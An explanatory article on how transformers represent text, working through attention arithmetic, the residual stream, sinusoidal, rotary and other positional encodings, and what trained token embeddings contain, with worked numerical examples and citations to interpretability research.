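# Positional encoding and the vectors inside transformers: what they represent and how far they can be read

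## How a transformer turns text into vectors

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence, usually text, as a list of numbers and revises all the lists together, layer after layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Most large language models today use a later variant, the decoder-only transformer, which takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it.

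The lists of numbers are vectors. Engineers choose how long the vectors are and write the rules for revising them, but training determines what the numbers stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. The gap does not come from complicated machinery, since *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) fits the whole decoder-only model, including its training, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode.

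### From text to token embeddings

A program called the tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "dog bites man" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would have to be very large and would fail on any new word, while single letters make sequences very long, so tokenizers usually use units in between. According to Phuong and Hutter, common words such as "is" often get their own token, rarer words break into segments such as "pre" or "ing", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that every word can be expressed. The 2017 English-German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Many tokenizers also mark the beginning of the sequence with a special BOS token. The example below omits it and treats each word of "dog bites man" as one token.

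Every token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, the token embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. This step involves no calculation and doesn't depend on the neighbouring words. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on language models, points out that "dog" maps to the same vector at position 1 and at position 100. These vectors had 512 components in the 2017 model, and in large models they can now have tens of thousands.

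Almost all of what follows compares vectors, usually by their dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies matching components and adds the results, so the dot product of (1, 1) and (2, 1) is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here √2 and √5, which gives 0.95. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors, whereas the dot product also scales with their lengths.

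### One attention step in numbers

After the lookup, the vector for "bites" holds nothing about who bites or who gets bitten. Attention is the part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of that other position's value comes across. For a query q and keys k₁, k₂ and so on, each with d components, the weight on position j is

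αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output of attention is the weighted average of the value vectors, using these weights.

Suppose that d is 2, the query for "bites" is (1, 1), and the three tokens have the keys and values below. The numbers are invented, and for now "bites" can attend to all three positions.

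| Token | Key | Query·key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.121 | 8.342 | 0.576 | (4, 0) |
| bites | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.140 | (1, 1) |
| man | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.284 | (0, 4) |

The output for "bites" is 0.576×(4, 0) + 0.140×(1, 1) + 0.284×(0, 4), or about (2.44, 1.28). People usually say that "bites" attends to "dog" with weight 0.576. "Dog" gets about twice the weight of "man" because its key is longer, even though the key for "man" points in exactly the same direction as the query (cosine 1) and the key for "dog" does not (cosine 0.95).

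Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d because they suspected that the gradients that drive learning would otherwise become extremely small for long vectors. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, long vectors would therefore spread the scores far apart, and the softmax would put nearly all its weight on one position.

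A real layer runs many such calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 components each. Another matrix maps each head's output back to the full vector length, and the layer adds up the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while its value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives.

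### The residual stream and the final prediction

The model adds the output of attention to the existing vector for "bites" rather than replacing it. A feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP) then takes the sum at each position, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The model adds this result to the sum. In the 2017 model, the intermediate vector had 2,048 components, four times as many as the input vector. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same matrices for all of them, so only attention moves information between positions. Barez and colleagues similarly describe attention in trained models as routing and combining information across tokens, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

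Because every step is an addition, the vector at one position after layer l is a running sum:

hₗ = h₀ + Σᵢ (Attnᵢ + FFNᵢ), with i running from 1 to l

Here h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, and Attnᵢ and FFNᵢ are the vectors that layer i's attention heads and feed-forward network add at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Its value hₗ after layer l is a hidden vector.

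If we ignore normalisation, someone could rotate the whole space of hidden vectors, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no reason for any single component, such as the 17th, to mean anything by itself, so researchers trying to read the vectors look for directions in the space instead. The model's internal units also have to share this space, because there are far more of them than there are dimensions. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the units that have already contributed outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1.

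The formula leaves out normalisation. In GPT-style models, each attention or feed-forward layer takes as input a rescaled copy of the hidden vector. Layer normalisation produces this copy by subtracting the mean of the components, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. A simpler version, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean or add an offset. Doubling the length of a hidden vector therefore makes practically no difference to the next layer's input, which is one argument for comparing hidden vectors by cosine similarity.

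After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with that vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Some models reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding, but even then the step does not undo the lookup, so the name is slightly misleading. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only an embedding and an unembedding, with no layers between them. Given "Barack", the best such a model can do is give a high score to "Obama", the token that often comes next, rather than to "Barack" itself.

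### Why word order needs help

The attention table above has no column for position. In "man bites dog" the same three rows appear in a different order, so the weighted sum for "bites" is still (2.44, 1.28), and its vector is identical in both sentences. So are the vectors for "dog" and "man". This property is called permutation equivariance, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the output vectors in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) prove it in a few lines of matrix algebra in *Position Information in Transformers*. Adding layers doesn't change the result. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) argues by induction that each layer receives shuffled but otherwise unchanged vectors from the one before, so it can only shuffle them too. The final vector for "dog" is therefore the same in both sentences, and a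 prediction made from it can't depend on whether the dog did the biting.

That argument holds only if every position can attend to the same set of tokens, which is not the case in decoder-only models. They use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The mask is needed because the model learns to predict the next token at every position at once, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the token it is meant to predict.

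With the mask on, "bites" in "dog bites man" attends only to "dog" and "bites", with weights 0.804 and 0.196, and its output is about (3.41, 0.20). In "man bites dog" it attends only to "man" and "bites", with weights 0.670 and 0.330, and its output is about (0.33, 3.01). The output for "bites" therefore differs between the two sentences even without position encoding. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, state the general result that masked self-attention is not permutation equivariant. Phuong and Hutter's statement that a transformer without position embeddings would treat a sequence as a "bag of words" is strictly true only of unmasked models.

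Still, the mask supplies order in a roundabout way. Put a full stop after each sentence. In the first layer the full stop attends to the same set of tokens in both cases, so its output is the same in both. Only in the second layer can it pick up the difference, from the vectors at "dog", "bites" and "man" that the first layer has already pulled apart. And nothing in the mask states directly that two tokens stand three places apart. Most models therefore add explicit position information, and there are three places to put it:

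- **In the embedding.** The model adds a position embedding, a vector that stands for the place in the sequence, to the token embedding before the first layer. The 2017 model did this with fixed sine and cosine waves; GPT-2 used a learned table.
- **In the queries and keys.** Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates them by angles proportional to position, inside each attention head that uses it.
- **In the attention scores.** The model adds a number to q·k that depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

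Leaving all three out and relying on the mask alone goes by the name NoPE.

The choice depends on which kind of position matters. Dufter and colleagues compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". The extra word changes the absolute position of every token after it, counted from the start, but hardly changes the meaning. The meaning depends on the relative position of "cat" and "dog", which stays the same.

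The choice of encoding also affects what the vectors contain. A position embedding is added to the residual stream only once, before the first layer, and later layers get it only if earlier ones pass it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that modern language models typically use rotary encoding instead, which acts on queries and keys and adds nothing to the stream. In such a model, the vector that enters the first layer for "dog" is just the token embedding, which contains no position information. Any position information in a deeper hidden vector must have come through attention.

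### Token embedding and hidden vector

People often use "embedding" for the vectors at every depth, which causes a good deal of confusion. The token embedding for "bank" comes from a table and is the same whether the text concerns money or rivers. Barez and colleagues use the same word to illustrate that a reader needs the rest of the sentence to know which concept is present. Inside the model, that information can reach the vector at "bank" only through attention, which is how the hidden vector comes to depend on context.

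In a decoder-only model, a token's hidden vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "bank" can include something about rivers in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", however many layers the model has, because there "river" comes later and the mask blocks it. The model can resolve the ambiguity only at a later position. A hidden vector can thus lack information that a human reader of the full sentence would take for granted. It can also hold information that has little to do with its own token, since the model uses the vector at "bites", for example, to predict the next word. Elhage and colleagues dropped the word "embedding" for middle-layer vectors partly because they believe that parts of the residual stream often carry information about other tokens.

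### Recoverable, used, correctly described

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden vectors as input, on one layer of a chatbot, and the probe predicts with high accuracy whether the chatbot will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. The result shows that information about refusal can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model uses it. Earlier layers might represent something else, such as an alarming topic, that affects both the vector and the refusal by separate routes. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the vector and see whether the refusals change.

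Such tests do not always agree with the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of the drop. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

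A description of a vector can be wrong even when an experiment seems to support it. For example, a researcher may find a direction in the space of hidden vectors, see that pushing the vectors along it makes the model more candid, and name it the honesty direction. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a direction may mix several concepts, or work by a shortcut that the model does not normally take. In either case the name is wrong, even though the intervention succeeded. Automatic labelling has a similar weakness. A program writes a description of an internal feature, which is scored on how well it predicts which new texts activate the feature. The score is evidence about when the feature is active, but not about what it does in the model. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Joshi and colleagues, report that these scores can be high even for random structure.

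Papers fairly often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable. One of their examples is the verb "encodes", which a paper may use after a successful probe and a reader may take to mean that the model uses the concept in its computation.

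## What the formulas for sinusoidal and rotary encoding imply

Some claims about position follow from the encoding formulas alone. They hold whatever weights training produces, so we can establish them without a probe or an intervention. They describe limits on what a model can do with word order and correct a few common misunderstandings of rotary encoding.

### Sinusoidal encoding

Vaswani and colleagues fill the position embedding with pairs of numbers, one sine and one cosine per pair. For position pos and pair i,

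PE(pos, 2i) = sin(ωᵢ·pos)

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(ωᵢ·pos), with ωᵢ = 1/10000^(2i/d)

d is the number of components in the vector, so a vector with 512 components has 256 pairs. The frequency ωᵢ is the angle, in radians, that pair i turns through per token. Each pair can be pictured as the tip of a clock hand. The fastest hand turns 1 radian per token and completes a circle in 2π (about 6.3) tokens. Each hand after that is slower than the one before by the same factor, and the slowest takes nearly 10,000·2π (about 62,800) tokens.

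The fastest-rotating pair of coordinates turns one radian per position, and because 2π is irrational, it never returns to exactly the same angle at a whole-number position. But at position 710 it is within 0.0001 radians of its angle at position 0, so in practice only the slower pairs distinguish the two positions.

Moving k places along the text adds ωk to the angle of each hand. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* proves the consequence with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states it for any fixed k:

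sin(ω(pos+k)) = cos(ωk)·sin(ω·pos) + sin(ωk)·cos(ω·pos)

cos(ω(pos+k)) = −sin(ωk)·sin(ω·pos) + cos(ωk)·cos(ω·pos)

The four coefficients on the right depend on k but not on pos, and together they form a rotation matrix. For k = 2, the same matrix therefore takes the encoding of position 3 to that of position 5, and the encoding of position 103 to that of position 105. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines because they hypothesised that a model would easily learn to attend by relative position if a shift by a fixed offset were always the same linear map.

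The dot product of two sinusoidal position embeddings is the sum of cos(ωᵢ(m − n)) over all sine-cosine pairs, so it depends only on the distance between positions m and n. Dufter and colleagues also list this property. Since cos(3ωᵢ) = cos(−3ωᵢ), the dot product is the same for a token three places back as for one three places ahead.

Attention doesn't compare the raw embeddings, however. It multiplies them by learned matrices first, and everything then depends on the matrices. If they amount to a rotation by one step, the score becomes the sum of cos(ωᵢ(m − 1 − n)), which peaks at the previous token and so does distinguish before from after. But suppose that they keep the sine of a pair and discard the cosine. The score is then

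sin(ωm)·sin(ωn) = ½cos(ω(m − n)) − ½cos(ω(m + n))

and the last term changes when both tokens move along the text together. Sinusoidal encoding makes attention by relative position possible, then, without enforcing it.

### Four terms in one score

The model adds the position embedding to the token embedding before it computes queries and keys. Write x for a token embedding, p for a position embedding, and M for the product of the query and key matrices, W_qᵀW_k. Leaving out normalisation and the division by √d, the first-layer score between positions m and n is

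q·k = xₘᵀMxₙ + xₘᵀMpₙ + pₘᵀMxₙ + pₘᵀMpₙ

In "dog bites man", counting from 0, "bites" is at position 1 and "dog" is at position 0. The first term of the score between them depends only on the two words, so it would be the same anywhere in the text. The second pairs the word "bites" with position 0, whatever token is there. The third pairs position 1 with the word "dog". The fourth depends only on the two positions, so a head that relied on it alone would attend to the same place in every text.

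Much of the early work on relative position modified this formula. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced rotary encoding, reviews the changes. Dai and colleagues replaced pₙ with a vector for the distance m − n, and pₘ with learned constants. Ke and colleagues examined the two mixed terms and found little correlation between words and absolute positions. But He and colleagues argued that only the mixed terms can fully model relative position, and kept them in a relative form. Both groups could be right, because they were partly discussing different versions of the same terms, one absolute and one relative.

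The expansion is exact only in the first layer. After that, attention has mixed vectors from several positions, and a hidden vector no longer splits neatly into a word part and a position part. A head also computes its values from x + p, so what it passes on from "dog" can include the information that "dog" stood at position 0.

### Deriving rotary encoding

Su and colleagues began by requiring the dot product of query and key to depend only on the two token vectors and the distance between them, then solved for a rule that guarantees this.

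The two-component case contains the whole idea. Put the query and the key at the same position. The distance is zero wherever that position is, so the product of their lengths must be the same everywhere, and the simplest way to achieve this is to leave the lengths alone. Only the angles remain to express position. The difference between the two angles may depend on the distance but on nothing else about position, so each step along the text has to add the same amount, θ. The rule is therefore to rotate the query at position m by mθ, and the key at position n by nθ. As a matrix, the rotation is

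R(m) = [[cos mθ, −sin mθ], [sin mθ, cos mθ]]

where the inner brackets are its rows. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. R(m)ᵀR(n) thus turns a vector back by m steps and forward by n, which is the same as turning it by n − m steps:

(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n − m)k

Take a query and a key that are both (1, 0), with θ equal to 1.

| Query position | Key position | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
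|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | (0.284, −0.959) | (−0.990, 0.141) | −0.416 |
| 105 | 103 | (−0.241, −0.971) | (−0.782, 0.623) | −0.416 |

All four rotated vectors are different, but both dot products equal cos 2. Rotation cannot produce the term in m + n that sinusoidal encoding allowed, whatever the weights are. Absolute position can still affect the score if the hidden vectors already contain it, because q and k are computed from those vectors.

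A real attention head divides its queries and keys into pairs of components and rotates each pair at its own frequency, θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), where d is now the size of the head rather than of the whole hidden vector. With a head size of 128 and the usual base of 10,000, there are 64 pairs. The fastest has a wavelength of 6.3 tokens, the 33rd about 628, and the slowest about 54,400. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 36 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn, while the slowest rotates by less than 7 degrees. Some newer models use a base of 500,000, which at this head size lengthens the slowest wavelength to about 2.6 million tokens.

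Implementations of rotary encoding differ in which components they pair. Su and colleagues pair neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout that pairs each component in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. Reordering components doesn't change what a model can compute, but reading frequencies off the trained weights requires knowing the layout.

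The derivation shows that rotation satisfies the requirement, but not whether anything else does. A machine learning researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked through the alternatives in a blog post. He assumed that the encoding multiplies queries and keys by matrices, that only relative position matters, and that the effect varies smoothly with distance. Shifting by s and then by t must also equal shifting by s + t. The few families of matrices that meet these conditions give rotation, exponential decay, a combination of the two, no encoding, or an unusual class in which scores contain polynomials in the distance. Exponential growth also meets the conditions, but it is undesirable because attention would grow rapidly as tokens get further apart.

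### What rotary encoding leaves unrotated

Rotary encoding does not add anything to the residual stream or change the values. *Translution* (2025) lays out the steps, in which a head rotates its queries and keys but computes its values from the unrotated input. The rotated vectors are used only to compute the attention weights.

If a text consists of the same token repeated 500 times, with no BOS token in front, a rotary model produces exactly the same hidden vector at all 500 positions in every layer.

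The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, every position holds the same token embedding, so a given head computes the same value vector v everywhere. Its attention weights may vary a great deal, because rotation makes the scores depend on distance. But the weights add up to 1, and the output is

α₁v + α₂v + … = (α₁ + α₂ + …)v = v

whatever the individual weights are. The feed-forward layer receives the same input at every position and adds the same output. All the vectors are therefore still identical when they enter the second layer, where the argument applies again.

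The causal mask doesn't help the model tell the positions apart, because the first position averages one copy of v, the last averages 500 copies, and both get v. The prediction after 500 repetitions therefore matches the prediction after one, apart from rounding errors, so the model can't count how often the token occurred. The argument fails for a model with sinusoidal or learned position embeddings, because the vectors that enter the first layer already differ. It also fails for an older scheme by Shaw and colleagues, which Su and colleagues describe, because that scheme adds a vector for relative distance to the values as well as the keys.

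In a rotary model, position affects the residual stream only because tokens have different value vectors. The rotation can change how much the values of "dog" and "man" each contribute to the vector at "bites", but it doesn't add position information to the values themselves. If a vector deep in the model encodes that "dog" came two places earlier, the model must have computed that from the mixture of values.

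### How a mask and a BOS token reveal position

A single distinct token at the start, such as BOS at position 0, is enough to break the symmetry. If a head's queries are all zero, its scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every position the mask allows. Rotating a zero vector leaves it unchanged, so the construction works with both rotary encoding and NoPE.

Let the value for BOS be 1 and the value for every other token be 0. Position 1 can attend to two tokens, one of which is BOS, so its output is 1/2. The output is 1/10 at position 9 and 1/100 at position 99. In general, the output at position t is 1/(t + 1), the reciprocal of the number of tokens so far, so it encodes the absolute position.

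Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) conjectured in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each position. They found that models without a causal mask failed to train properly when the position encoding was removed.

A year later, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) proved this possible in two theorems. The first shows that some choice of weights lets the first layer of a model without position encoding recover absolute position. The second shows that later layers can use this to implement relative encoding, so that the attention score becomes a function of content plus a function of distance. The second step could work as follows. If the vector at each position contains its position number and a constant 1, a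 head can form the query (1, −m) at position m and the key (n, 1) at position n. Their dot product is n − m, which falls by one for every step the key moves back.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a real model may not be able to make much use of them. To get t from 1/(t + 1), the model must compute a reciprocal. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go!* that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which they regard as a practical limitation. That theorem guarantees that a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, but not that a layer of ordinary size can do so or that training would find the weights.

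The signal also has poor resolution at later positions. It drops by 1/6 between positions 1 and 2, but by only about 1/10,000 between positions 99 and 100. A model could probably use it to tell the beginning of a text from the middle, but finding exactly the 4,000th token would be much harder. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) makes the related point that an activation of this kind lets a model do less than absolute position embeddings do.

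A causal model can reveal position even without BOS, provided that its tokens differ. If a head attends evenly to t + 1 independent random vectors, the variance of their average is 1/(t + 1) times the variance of a single vector, so attention outputs tend to get shorter further into the text. Chi and colleagues built a theory on this effect in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023). They also gave random input vectors to a causal transformer with random, frozen weights, and trained a probe to recover each position from the hidden vectors. The probe partly succeeded, and its error fell as they added layers. As *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) summarises the theory, the variance in each layer of such a model decreases for later positions. Because the architecture alone provides some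 information about position, a successful position probe is weak evidence that training taught a model anything about it.

Counting also qualifies the usual description of rotary encoding as purely relative. That description holds for the scores, but the softmax divides by a sum over all visible positions, and this sum has more terms later in the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, write the weight from position i to position j, when the score depends only on distance, as

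αᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ exp(f(r)), with r running from 0 to i

If every token in the text of the earlier example has the key (1, 0), and the scores are divided by √2 as usual, the attention weight from position 5 to position 3 is 0.113. The weight from position 105 to position 103 is 0.006, although the score is the same, because the total weight is divided among 106 tokens instead of 6.

Ruscio and colleagues observe that position 0 can attend only to itself, so its hidden vector at every layer depends only on that token. In a model whose input always begins with BOS, this vector is the same for every input, and later positions can use it as a fixed reference point. Ruscio and colleagues also measured how much absolute position affects attention scores in trained models, and those results are part of the evidence from attention heads.

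### Whether rotary scores must fall with distance

Rotary encoding is often described as making attention between two tokens weaker the farther apart they are. This claim goes back to Su and colleagues, who present "long-term decay" as a property of their chosen frequencies and find it desirable because distant words usually have less to do with each other. Barbero and colleagues dispute that the decay has to happen, and think it is unlikely to be the main reason rotary encoding works.

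The original argument treats each pair of components as an arrow of length 1, pointing at the angle (m − n)θᵢ. At distance zero all the arrows point the same way, so their sum is long. As the distance grows, the faster pairs point in scattered directions and partly cancel. Su and colleagues rearrange the formula for the score to show that its absolute value can't exceed a bound proportional to the lengths of such sums. Their plot shows the average length falling as the distance grows to about 250.

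I see no error in the algebra, but it proves less than the claim, because a score doesn't have to fall when its upper bound does. The bound also applies to the score's absolute value, so a negative score can rise towards zero and still stay within it.

The table shows both cases for a head of size 128 whose query is all ones. The key is either identical to the query or its opposite, all minus ones. Each score is divided by 128 so that the score for the identical key starts at 1.

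| Distance in tokens | Identical key | Opposite key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The score for the identical key falls, much as Su and colleagues describe, while the score for the opposite key rises with every row. Barbero and colleagues observe more generally that the decay argument covers only queries and keys that start out aligned.

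Barbero and colleagues also prove that, for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest attention weight at exactly that distance. Such a key is a copy of the query rotated by the chosen number of steps, so that the encoding's own rotation cancels the offset only at that distance. For the all-ones query and a key built for distance 100, the score is 0.48 at distance 0, 1 at distance 100, and 0.48 again at distance 200. The same construction with a distance of 1 produces a head that attends to the previous token, and they report heads of this type in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google.

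Barbero and colleagues prove that a purely positional head, which rotation makes possible, can't exist without position encoding, even with a causal mask. Without encoding, identical hidden vectors produce identical keys, so a head must give them the same score wherever they are in the sequence. This doesn't contradict Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose construction first makes the hidden vectors differ by writing position into them.

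Their other theorem is that if queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. A zero average alone doesn't rule out scores that shrink with distance. But rotating a standard Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so the whole distribution of scores is the same at distance 1,000 as at distance 1.

A narrower version of the claim is true. With the standard frequencies, the advantage of a similar token over an unrelated one shrinks with distance on average. If the key is a copy of a random query, the expected score follows the falling column of the table, while for an unrelated key it stays at zero. A head can avoid most of this decline by relying on its slowest pairs. At head size 128, the score from an aligned slowest pair falls by less than 1% over 1,000 tokens.

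*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by analysing only the slowly rotating components. These produce a decay with distance, but a much smaller one than an explicit distance penalty would. Over several layers, the causal mask also counteracts this decay, because early tokens can influence a late position through more and more intermediate positions. *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists as a property of rotary encoding that attention between any query and key decreases on average with distance. The opposite key shows that this does not hold for every pair.

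Barbero and colleagues note that researchers have justified raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 by arguing that this slows the decay and so helps with long texts. The larger base may well help, but if decay is optional, it must do so for a different reason.

### Biases added to the score

Designers who do want attention to weaken with distance can simply write it into the score. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance:

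score = q·k − s(m − n)

Each head has its own constant s. The softmax's exponential turns the penalty into a factor of exp(−s(m − n)) that multiplies a token's unnormalised weight. With s = 0.1, that factor is 0.37 for a token 10 places back and about 0.00005 for one 100 places back. A large enough q·k can still outweigh the penalty, but unlike rotation, the penalty always reduces a token's weight more as distance grows.

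T5, a text-to-text model that Raffel and colleagues published in 2020, uses a more flexible version. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how T5 learns the numbers it adds to the scores, and how these numbers depend on relative position. Training could in principle favor distant tokens over near ones. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, points out that T5's method requires the full table of scores between all pairs of positions, which many faster forms of attention avoid constructing. Rotary encoding doesn't need this table because it works on each query and key separately.

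ALiBi is closer to rotary encoding than it looks. It belongs to the odd polynomial class in the Jane Street analysis. Adding two suitable components to every query and key, and replacing the rotation with a matrix that makes one component grow steadily with time, gives the dot product exactly ALiBi's linear penalty. The author calls this impractical to implement. Neither ALiBi nor T5's method changes the values, so the identical-token argument applies to both, as it does to rotary encoding.

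None of these results constrain the query and key matrices, which strongly affect a head's behaviour. Training could shrink a head's fast pairs to almost nothing, making the head nearly insensitive to small changes in word order, or it could shrink the slow pairs, leaving a head that responds to little except position. The formulas allow either outcome, so finding out which one a given model has learned requires measurement, starting with its embeddings and weights.

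## What trained token and position embeddings contain

The token and position embedding tables are the easiest trained weights to inspect, because each row belongs to a known token or position. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stores 50,257 token embeddings of 768 components each, or about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's 124 million parameters. It also stores 1,024 position embeddings of the same length. Current models still have a token table but mostly add no position vectors, so the findings about GPT-2's position table are mainly of historical interest, though they include a good test of how much anyone can infer from inspecting weights.

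### Which tokens lie close together

The average of GPT-2 small's token embeddings is far from zero, and this shared component can give two unrelated tokens a fairly high cosine similarity. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average before comparing tokens. The next strongest pattern is a split into two clusters, one for tokens that begin with a space and one for the rest. GPT-2's tokenizer has separate tokens, for example, for "dog" with and without a space in front.

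In newer models too, a word's nearest neighbours are mostly typographical variants of it. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined six of these models, with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" are all the same word with different capitalisation, a leading space or a leading full stop, rather than "running", "runner" or "ran". A likely reason is that "run" and "Run" mean the same thing and are followed by similar text, while "running" fits into sentences differently. Lack of training can't be the reason, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

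The tables also reflect meaning, but more loosely. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the embeddings around each token. Tokens with low estimates often had neighbours with related meanings, unlike tokens with high estimates. They also found that the tables of different models often arrange tokens in similar directions relative to one another. The arrangements were similar enough that they could transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden vectors to change a model's behaviour, between models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

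Lee and colleagues conclude that token embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, roughly a smooth curved surface inside the larger space. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) takes the opposite position in its title. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts that the embeddings often fail statistical tests for a single smooth surface, and assumes only that small neighbourhoods lie near one surface or a few. The neighbourhoods Lee and colleagues describe could still exist under that weaker assumption, but a map of meaning across the whole vocabulary would be harder to justify.

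GPT-2 also uses its token table as the unembedding, which affects what the rows can mean. A model with no layers can't properly predict "Obama" after "Barack" from a shared table, because the score is the dot product of the two rows, so "Barack" after "Obama" would get the same score. If we remove all of GPT-2's layers and ignore position, the highest-scoring next token for almost every token is the token itself. In some of the exceptions, a token with a leading space has a higher score for the version without the space, whose vector points in nearly the same direction but is longer.

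Lopardo and colleagues (2026), whom Shravan cites, compared models that share one table between input and output with similar models that use separate tables. The shared tables looked more like the separate output tables than the input ones. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the output side affecting the shared rows more than the input side does early in training. A row in GPT-2's shared table may therefore reflect when its token is a good prediction more than what the token means as input.

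### Frequency and undertrained tokens

In GPT-2 small, common tokens have shorter embeddings on average. Component 138 also varies with token frequency, and the learned scales in many of the normalisation layers enlarge it. This is an exception to the argument that no single component has to mean anything, because those scales act on each component separately. GPT-2 might use component 138 to start from how common each token is and then adjust for context, but we can't tell from the weights alone.

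Some tokens are so rare in training that their embeddings are nearly useless. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, using a separate sample of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, so a username that appears thousands of times in that sample gets its own token, even if the model's training text hardly contains it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote about such "glitch tokens" in 2023. A model that receives one may produce garbled or unrelated text.

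In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) showed how to find these tokens from a model's weights. In a model with separate input and output tables, an input row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the training text. The row of an unseen token therefore stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. A very short input embedding suggests that its token may have been missing from the training text.

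That test doesn't work for a shared table, because training adjusts every output row at every step. But training pushes the rows of tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, then look for other rows that point the same way. They test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token, and count a candidate as confirmed if its probability stays below 1%.

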